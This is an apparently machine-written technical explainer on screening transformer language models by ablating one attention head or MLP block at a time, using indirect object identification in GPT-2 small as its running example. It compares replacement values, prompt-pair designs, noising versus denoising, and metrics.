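# Screening transformer language models for candidate circuits by ablating one component at a time

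## What a single-component screen measures

A single-component screen is a way to find which parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. An experimenter disables one part, runs the network on a fixed set of prompts, records how much the performance changes, and restores the part before moving on to the next. The experimenter then ranks the parts by the size of the change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal computations, mostly apply the procedure to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

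Disabling a component tests directly whether a model's output depends on it. Researchers turned to such interventions partly because inspection had proved unreliable. Early studies treated a map of a transformer's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one, as an explanation of the output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers came to doubt this view. Experimenters could alter the weights drastically without changing the prediction, and deleting the words with the highest weights often made little difference.

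### A transformer as a sum of parts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned representation of the token, and each layer in turn adds something to it.

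A layer has two stages. The first consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The second stage is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the model's neurons. Below, "component" means an attention head or an MLP block, unless the text names neurons or other units.

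Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector the name "residual stream" and pointed out how simple its structure is. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The heads within one layer also add up. The usual description joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer as a sum of separate contributions. At the last token position, therefore:

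final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

One more matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits.

An experimenter can remove a single component because its output is one term in a sum. Replacing that term with another value still gives every later component a vector of the right dimension, so the model still runs. However, removing a term slightly changes the weight of all the others, because the model rescales the vector according to its overall magnitude before each stage and again before the unembedding. It can also change the outputs of later components, because each component computes its output from the sum of everything before it.

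### The running example

The example used throughout is a task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence and John its subject, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A model can solve it by outputting whichever of the two names appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in its literature. Researchers have characterised the heads involved one by one, so anyone who runs a screen on IOI can compare the ranking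 with a published answer.

The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56, with the correct name ahead in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name still had an average probability of only 49%, because much of the rest goes to tokens that are neither name. The logit difference does not depend on those tokens, so a component that only makes names in general more likely scores zero.

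The logit difference also fits the additive structure of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, which adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components contribute. Measured in probability, the same component would look important on one prompt and trivial on another, because an increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

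### The effect of one component

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that lacks the information it carried about the input, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the output on a different prompt. With m for the metric (here the logit difference), the number that a screen assigns to component c is:

effect of c = average over prompts x of [ m(x, with c ablated) − m(x, intact model) ]

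If ablating a head lowers the mean logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56, the effect is −1.0, and the head was helping. A positive effect means that the model does better without the component. For example, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero), whose output lowers the score of the name the model should produce. A ranking should therefore order components by the absolute size of the effect and keep the sign.

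A component's measured effect depends on the prompts, the replacement value and the metric as well as on the component itself. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classifies the field's causal claims, giving component effects their own class and treating the population of tests behind the average as part of the claim. For example, "Head 9.9 matters for IOI" is shorthand for a statement about certain templates and a certain replacement. The average can also hide variation. A component that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero.

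Activation patching is a closely related intervention. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores a component's activation (the values it computed), then substitutes that activation while running the model on a second prompt and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The two share a language, a grammatical form and a kind of question, so any change in the output must come from the landmark. Zeroing the same activation would remove its information about the landmark and the shared features all at once. Some patching is also a form of ablation. In IOI, copying an activation from a prompt with three unrelated names into the Mary-and-John prompt removes the information about who is who but keeps the sentence structure.

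### Total effect and direct effect

A component can influence the output by two routes. Its term stays in the sum and reaches the unembedding, and later components take that sum as their input and change their own outputs accordingly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separated the two with definitions from causal inference:

total effect = m(c replaced, all later components recomputed) − m(intact model)

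direct effect = m(c replaced, all other components held at their original outputs) − m(intact model)

A screen by ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect takes much less computation. If the final rescaling factor stays fixed, the logits are a linear function of the component outputs, and the direct effect on the logits is the new output minus the old one, divided by that factor and multiplied by the unembedding matrix. When the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the component's own contribution with its sign reversed, so a single run of the intact model gives the direct effects of all components. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used such a decomposition to look for knowledge of medical terms in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote the logits as a sum with one adjustable weight per head and MLP block, and noted that this sum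 omits the effects a component has through later layers.

Measuring only a component's direct effect can miss much of its influence on the answer. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so a component that works at the second "John" can affect the prediction at the end of the sentence only through a later head. Its direct effect is exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it. McGrath and colleagues measured total and direct effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while nearly all of the effect of ablating the last layers was direct.

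For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that a component's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that used it. Instead, later components changed their outputs in a way that made up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives self-repair as a reason why ablation can underestimate a component, but adds that the direct readout becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. The total and direct effects measure different things, and a large gap between them is worth investigating.

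### The size of the search

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 156 components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports 720 heads in GPT-2 large and 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. The number of components depends on the architecture as well as the number of parameters. Among the models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks combined, and Qwen3 4B has 1,188. The models in that paper each have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

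The screen runs a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each component on every prompt. Screening GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 156,000 passes, which is modest for such a small model. Screening 350,208 neurons on the same number of prompts would take about 350 million.

A single-component screen of GPT-2 small tests each of the model's 156 components, but none of the 12,090 pairs they form or the far more numerous larger sets. The combined effect of a group of heads may not follow from their individual effects. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reran the IOI task and scored sets of heads on whether they suffice to produce the behaviour, with a pass mark of 0.9. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but a set of three passed.

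### Why a ranking is not a circuit

Researchers want to explain a model's behaviour in terms of circuits. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose connections are the routes by which one component's output enters another's input. Because every component takes its input from the running sum, each one can connect to any component in a later layer. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

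For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its core has three steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to direct the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The account thus specifies the components, the connections between them, and the role of each component.

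A candidate is a component or set of components that a screen has picked out but nobody has yet tested further. An established circuit is one whose components, connections and roles have all passed tests on data not used to find it.

An invented example shows how much the two differ. Let A, B and C be components in successive layers, and let C add 3 to the logit difference when it receives the right input and nothing otherwise. In a chain, B needs A's signal and C needs B's. In a junction, A and B are independent and C needs signals from both. In an amplifier, B boosts A's signal, and C responds only if it receives both the original signal and the boost. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of cutting one connection while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

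| Wiring | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate C | Cut only A→B | Cut only A→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (A→B→C) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Junction (A→C, B→C) | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Amplifier (A→B, A→C, B→C) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The screen produces the first three columns of numbers, which are the same for all three wirings. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the chain and the amplifier look identical when one patches whole components. Path patching distinguishes them by replacing a component's output only where it enters one chosen later component.

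The effects also don't show what role each component plays. A might detect the repeated name, or it might supply a constant that B needs on any English sentence. Replacing A's output with zero gives a loss of 3 in both cases. Wang and colleagues had to identify the roles from other evidence. To test whether the three name mover heads copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

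The top-ranked components also don't necessarily work when the rest are removed. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of each of the 604 connections in a model of the fly's visual system, then kept only the top-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. It took a median of 320 connections, more than half the total, to reproduce the full model's response on six of eight test clips.

### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

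Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory work, and a screen is exploratory. In exploratory work, the experimenter patches components one at a time, usually across the whole model, to form a hypothesis about which parts may be involved. In confirmatory work, the experimenter tests an existing hypothesis about a circuit by intervening on many components at once and checking whether performance changes as predicted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual order of work in five steps: choose a behaviour that the model performs well, decide what counts as a component, locate the important components by intervention, work out what each does, and evaluate the resulting circuit. The screen does part of the third step. It makes the later steps manageable, provided that the important components are among the candidates. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, compared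 with 12,090 for all 156 components, and an experimenter can study the wiring and attention weights of ten heads by hand.

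## What to put in place of the removed component

An experimenter running a screen must choose a value to replace each component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but zeroing a component can damage the model much more than removing only the information it carries would.

Suppose a head outputs the number 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. (A real head outputs a vector, but one number is enough here.) A later component uses this number to choose between two answers. If it receives 4, the model gives the first answer a probability of 99% and the second 1%. If it receives 6, the probabilities are reversed, and if it receives 5, each answer gets 50%. If it receives a number below 3, the later component stops working, and the model produces mostly unrelated tokens and gives each answer only 0.1%.

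The head carries one bit of information, which distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Replacing its output with the mean, 5, removes only that bit, so the later component still works and the model splits its probability evenly between the answers. Replacing it with zero also takes the later component's input below 3, which breaks that component. Most of the damage then comes from removing baseline activity that was present on every prompt and carried no information about them.

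KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, puts numbers on the damage. With p for the intact model's probability of a token and q for the ablated model's:

loss = average over prompts of [ sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q) ]

The loss is zero when the ablation leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, it is 0.64 with mean ablation and 6.85 with zero ablation, so a screen that used zero ablation would score this head more than ten times as high.

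### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing, which is misleading information that the replacement value introduces.

Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement may be a value that belongs to a different prompt, so that the model treats the current prompt as if it were that one. In the example, replacing 4 with 6 makes the model 99% confident in the wrong answer, for a loss of 4.50. The replacement may instead conflict with the information from other components, as the zero does in the example. Later components then receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which researchers call off-distribution, and training did not ensure that they would respond sensibly to it.

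A screen is usually meant to find the components that carry information a behaviour needs, so it should measure deletion, the effect of losing that information. Spoofing, in which the replacement value supplies misleading information, inflates the result. Keeping activations on-distribution isn't enough to prevent spoofing, because an ordinary value can still be misleading if it comes from the wrong prompt. Li and Janson point out that the outputs of a model's components almost determine one another, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that the model has never processed. Many of these combinations are harmless, because later components respond to the new value much as they would to the old one.

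### Zero and mean ablation

In the formulas below, c(x) is the output of component c on prompt x, and M(x, a) is the model's prediction on x when the value a replaces c(x).

zero ablation: M(x, 0)

mean ablation: M(x, μ), where μ is the average of c(x′) over a set of reference prompts x′

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) writes a head's output as c(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is constant and δ(x) is a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For example, if the output varies by ±1 around 5, mean ablation removes the ±1 and keeps the 5.

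Later components can depend heavily on the constant part of an earlier component's output. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, shrank GPT-2 small by permanently removing the components that a task did not need. In this setting, zero ablation deletes a component outright, while mean ablation replaces it with a fixed vector. They worked from the last layer to the first and removed each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With mean ablation, the model still got 100% accuracy with only two of its 144 heads and all of its MLP blocks. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model had shrunk by more than about 20%, and repeated runs at the same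 threshold gave different results. They attribute the gap to zero ablation giving later components off-distribution inputs. Their procedure removes components cumulatively, so it doesn't directly measure the error in a single-component ranking.

The choice of reference prompts determines which information mean ablation preserves. For example, a component that signals only that some name has occurred twice would hardly vary in its output across IOI prompts. Replacing that output with its mean over IOI prompts would therefore preserve the signal, and the component would score near zero. Wang and colleagues took their mean over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes the signal.

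The mean should also be specific to the token position. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a separate mean for each of those positions would nearly identify the prompt. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They did not zero-ablate the first position, which holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt and that heads often attend to when nothing else is relevant.

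The mean isn't always a safe replacement. If the later component in the example failed on inputs between 4.5 and 5.5, which the head never produces, the mean would break it just as zero does. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the model's output is a linear function of the component's output and the loss is squared error, but without linearity it can be arbitrarily bad.

### Resample and counterfactual ablation

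resample ablation: M(x, c(x′)), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random

counterfactual ablation: M(x, c(x\*)), where x\* is an edited copy of x

Resampling always supplies a value that the component actually produces, which helps when the mean falls into a gap like the one just described. But that value carries information about a different prompt. In the example, half of the draws match the original output and the other half push the model towards the wrong answer. The average loss is 2.25, compared with 0.64 with mean replacement, although both methods remove the same bit. Because the draws are random, a stable estimate also takes more runs.

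Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by changing only the information of interest. For IOI, Li and Janson used the edit described earlier, which puts three unrelated names in the prompt. They also studied a task with prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year. In the edited prompt for that task, the first year ends in 01, so any two digits are an acceptable continuation. Everything that x and x\* share stays in place, so a component responsible only for the shared features will score near zero.

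Somebody has to design the edit for each task, and the two prompts need to match almost token for token. For broad behaviours, no suitable counterpart may exist. The replacement can also carry useful information, because x\* contains most of the words of x. The size of the effect also depends on the edit. In the example, the loss is 0.64 with a neutral x\* on which the head outputs 5, and 4.50 with an x\* that has the opposite answer.

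### Gaussian noise

Meng and colleagues used an older method in 2022 to study where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, stores facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower":

corrupted embedding = original embedding + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution

The experimenter adds noise to the embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, then restores the clean output of one part of the model and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Some of the original embedding's information survives because the embedding is still part of the sum. The sum also doesn't correspond to any real word, so it is likely to be off-distribution.

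Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing it with a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". When they restored groups of neighbouring MLP blocks on 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was barely visible with replacement, and across group sizes it was two to five times higher with noise. Replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model, so noise doesn't always exaggerate effects.

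Zhang and Nanda also repeated part of the IOI analysis on 500 prompts, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, replacement detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name mover heads and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also marked head 0.10 as harmful to performance, although it is one of the duplicate token heads that help with the task. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They regard this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism it is supposed to reveal, and they recommend replacement.

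Noise can also blur small effects. Li and Janson repeated the factual experiment in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant in place of the noisy embeddings. For groups of five attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23, restoring the clean output at the last token recovered an average of 7.0% of the lost probability under noise but only 1.7% with the constant. The highest recovery for any group was 20.2% under noise and 42.6% with the constant. The peak with the constant is high partly because they fitted it separately for each group to maximise recovery, but this doesn't explain the low values in the middle layers. There is little reason to use noise in a new screen, but it matters when reading older results because it can produce small positive effects almost everywhere.

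### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have performed without the component. Their answer is to use whichever constant does the least damage:

optimal ablation: M(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and the intact model's prediction

No formula gives a\* directly, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

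No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller loss, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's output on every prompt. By definition, g(a\*) is the smallest value of g. Now take any other method that chooses its replacement without regard to the prompt, whether a fixed value (zero or the mean) or a random draw (resampling). Since the choice is independent of the prompt, each value a that the method produces meets the same mix of prompts, and its average loss is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore an average of such terms, none of which is below g(a\*):

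loss of the method = average of g(a) over the values it produces ≥ g(a\*)

Like zero, mean and resample ablation, optimal ablation removes all the information the component carried about the prompt. If one of those three methods gives a larger loss than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise, where the replacement depends on the prompt. It also applies only to the loss the experimenter minimised, so a constant fitted to KL divergence may not give the smallest change in logit difference.

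In the example, the optimal constant is 5, the same as the mean. In a real model, it may be a value that represents uncertainty or a compromise between many prompts. Such a value doesn't always exist. If a component normally conveys exact information, every constant may convey something false, and some spoofing remains. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a fitted constant might cause the opposite error by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because idle duplicate mechanisms would waste capacity. An experimenter can limit the risk of overfitting by fitting the constant on one set of prompts and measuring the loss on another.

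### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson applied six ablation methods to each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI, measuring loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For each component, they divided the loss under optimal ablation by the loss under each other method. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

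| Method | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation is spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 suggests that this inflation varies a good deal between components, so it can change their ranking. A ranking by zero ablation reflects both how much information a component carries and how much removing its constant part disrupts later components. Some components may rank near the top because of this disruption, and they can push more relevant ones below the cut-off.

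Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable benchmark for IOI, where good edited prompts exist, but it can be wrong about which components matter. The correlation over all 156 components depends largely on how the many minor ones rank, while someone running a screen cares mostly about the top ten or so. The median ratio likewise describes a typical component rather than a leading candidate. The figures come from one task in one small model, and the size of the distortion may differ elsewhere. The type of ablation also affects whether a whole circuit appears to work, which is a problem for anyone trying to replicate one.

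### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference prompts and no fitting, which matters when the prompts have no common structure. Park and colleagues studied attention heads in models trained to reason at length about mathematics problems. Their prompts varied in length and content, and a given token position could fall at any stage of the reasoning, so an average by position had little meaning. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they applied mean ablation to five heads from the circuit they associated with reasoning and, separately, to five from the circuit of the model before its reasoning training. Both ablations reduced the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They switched to zero ablation for the main experiments because mean ablation did not distinguish the two sets of heads.

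If a method fails to separate two groups of heads, the groups may matter equally, so the failure doesn't show that the method is too weak. Zero ablation produced larger contrasts in the same model. When Park and colleagues removed a third group of heads, which they had linked to trivia questions, the scores on all four benchmarks fell to zero. This collapse might mean that mathematical reasoning depends on these heads, but the scores would also be expected to collapse if the ablation had broken the model's ability to produce coherent text. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

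In other cases the choice makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated random groups of heads to find the five most important for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing all five lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 percentage points. Replacing their outputs with their means lowered it by 36.3 points. The 4.3-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy on general language tasks fell by 1.0 point with either method. For these heads, most of the damage evidently comes from losing the part of the output that varies with the prompt. However, the researchers had selected the heads by zero ablation, and they ablated them together. The result confirms that the group is important, but a screen by mean ablation might still have selected different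 heads.

### Choosing a method and checking it with a second

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between x and x\* | Leaves everything the two prompts share | Closely matched prompt pairs exist |
| Mean | Variation around the reference average | Leaves the constant part; may add a value the component never produces | Prompts share a template but have no good counterparts |
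| Resample | All information about x | Adds information about another prompt | The average may be an unnatural value |
| Optimal | All information about x | Leaves as little spoofing as any constant can | Checking candidates, or a whole screen if the cost is acceptable |
| Zero | All information about x and the constant part | May push later components off-distribution | No meaningful reference prompts exist, or the question is about complete removal |
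| Gaussian noise | Part of the information about x | Adds values unlike any real input | Reproducing older results |

A first screen should use counterfactual ablation if matched prompt pairs are available. Otherwise, it should use mean ablation by position for prompts that share a template and zero ablation for prompts that don't. The top candidates should then be measured again with a second method, using the same prompts and metric. After zero ablation, the second method should be mean ablation, which preserves the constant part of a component's output, or optimal ablation, which replaces it. After counterfactual or mean ablation, optimal ablation is the most informative check, and fitting constants for ten candidates takes far less compute than fitting them for all 156 components. The check should also include some components just below the cut-off, because a distorted ranking can leave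 relevant components there.

A candidate with a large effect under both methods stays on the list. If the effect is large under zero ablation but nearly disappears under mean ablation, later components probably need the candidate's constant output, and the result is little evidence that the candidate carries information about the prompt. If the effect is large under resampling but small under optimal ablation, most of the effect came from inserting information about the wrong prompt. If the two methods rank the candidates very differently, the experimenter should report both rankings and keep the components that score highly in either.

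## Choosing the prompts, the metric and the point of intervention

After choosing a replacement value, the experimenter has to decide which prompts to use, how to score the output, and where in the model to intervene. Each choice can hide a component that matters or give a high score to one that doesn't.

### Building prompt pairs

In counterfactual ablation and activation patching, the clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an edited copy that requires a different output. Replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on the other can have an effect only if the two outputs differ, so the choice of edit determines which components a screen can find.

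The two prompts should differ only in the feature under study, because otherwise an effect could come from any of the differences. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of possible edits to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names, in order | What the edit changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Nothing (clean prompt) | – |
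| Alice, John, John | The correct name | Where the model represents that name |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is repeated, and so the answer and its position | Components that track the repetition or the answer |
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer but not its position | Components that track which name is the answer |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name is repeated | Components that detect repetition |
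| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names | Most components that the task needs |

Zhang and Nanda showed how much the choice of prompt edit matters by restoring clean head outputs in corrupted IOI runs. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one name mover head (9.9), along with three S-inhibition heads and an induction head (5.5). An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and kept the second "John", they detected all three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) but no S-inhibition heads, and 9.9 was the only head detected with both edits.

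The circuit's structure may explain this. In the second experiment, the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect a name mover head's attention but can't give it the name to copy. Restoring a name mover head supplies the name directly. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several edits whenever a prompt has more than one important token.

Sometimes a single edit can't avoid changing two features. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a number. Changing the number from 8 to 3 makes the condition false and also changes the answer to "cat", so a patch that changes the answer could be carrying either piece of information. They added two prompts with the rule reversed, one with a true condition and the answer "cat", the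 other with a false condition and the answer "dog". They then copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last token, one layer at a time, into a run on the original prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 changed the output according to whether the source prompt's condition was true. From layer 23, the output matched the source prompt's answer word.

The prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score the quality of responses, compares a preferred response with a rejected one. The two usually differ in length, so it copies activations only over the length they share. But once the texts diverge, the same position can hold unrelated words, and a patch there changes much more than one feature. Names that split into different numbers of tokens cause the same problem in IOI, so experimenters usually use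 only single-token names.

Even a well-matched pair of prompts tests only one wording. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without corrupted prompts. They write five paraphrases of each of 100 task examples and look for patterns in the gradients (how the score responds to small changes in the model's weights) that persist across the examples. In GPT-2 small, their ten top-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the published circuit. A gradient method that used corrupted pairs did equally well, so on this task the new method made preparation easier but did not improve the ranking. Experimenters who use pairs can check whether the wording affects the result by repeating the screen on a few paraphrased templates.

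### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Noising copies a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether this disrupts the behavior. Denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether this restores it. The two can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose components A and B each send a later component a signal that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The later component computes either AND, which gives the correct answer (1) only when both signals are 1, or OR, which gives it when at least one signal is 1.

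| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is A AND B, noising either component changes it from 1 to 0, while denoising either one leaves it at 0. If the output is A OR B, noising either component leaves it at 1, while denoising either one raises it from 0 to 1. A noising screen therefore finds both inputs of an AND but misses both inputs of an OR, and a denoising screen does the reverse. Noising B puts the model in the same state as denoising A, with A at 1 and B at 0. The measured effects differ because the experimenter compares that state with the clean run when noising and with the corrupted run when denoising.

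*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested this problem in a one-layer transformer built to contain an OR. Two heads each output 1, and the model computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y, which gives 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. ACDC, one of the search methods tested, removes parts one after another and leaves each one out if the output barely changes. It discarded the first head and then kept the second, so it recovered only one of the two inputs. A single-component screen would give both heads a score of zero, because it restores the first before testing the second.

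When contributions add, noising and denoising both detect them. If A and B each add 1 to the logit difference, noising A lowers it by 1 and denoising A raises it by 1. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two directions to classify connections in GPT-2 small on IOI. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component. For AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR, removing one did little damage. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. The labels depend on the cut-off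 for keeping a connection. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some additive ones will be labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number in each direction.

Researchers often describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use the narrower phrases "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore". The narrower wording matters because a component with no effect under noising may still take part in the computation, as both inputs of an OR gate do. A large effect under noising shows only that the model fails with that particular replacement value while everything outside the component's influence stays clean.

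The word "sufficient" is just as misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation was recorded with the head and both words intact and so already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone has no effect, since "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, while noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

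If compute allows, a screen that uses matched prompts should run in both directions, noising and denoising, and any component with a large effect in either direction should be a candidate. Zero and mean ablation correspond to noising because they put an uninformative value into a clean run. A screen that uses only these methods will tend to miss components whose role another component can fill.

### How the metric can hide an effect

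Besides the logit difference, common metrics are accuracy (the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks first), the probability of the correct answer, its log-probability, and the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The same intervention can have a large effect on one metric and a small effect on another. In the table below, each ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 from a different starting value. For simplicity, the model has only two possible answers, so a logit difference of d gives the correct one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

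| Logit difference | Correct answer ranks first | Change in probability (percentage points) | Change in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 5 | Yes → yes | −0.6 | −0.006 | 0.005 |
| 4 → 1 | Yes → yes | −25.1 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 → −2 | Yes → no | −61.2 | −1.81 | 1.01 |
| −5 → −8 | No → no | −0.6 | −2.99 | 0.014 |

Near the ceiling, where the model is almost certain of the correct answer, only the logit difference changes much. Log-probability can't rise above 0, so it saturates once the correct answer has nearly all the probability. Near the floor, log-probability still falls, but probability and accuracy barely change. Accuracy changes in only one row. If several components each contribute a little, a screen by accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever one pushes the answer across the threshold.

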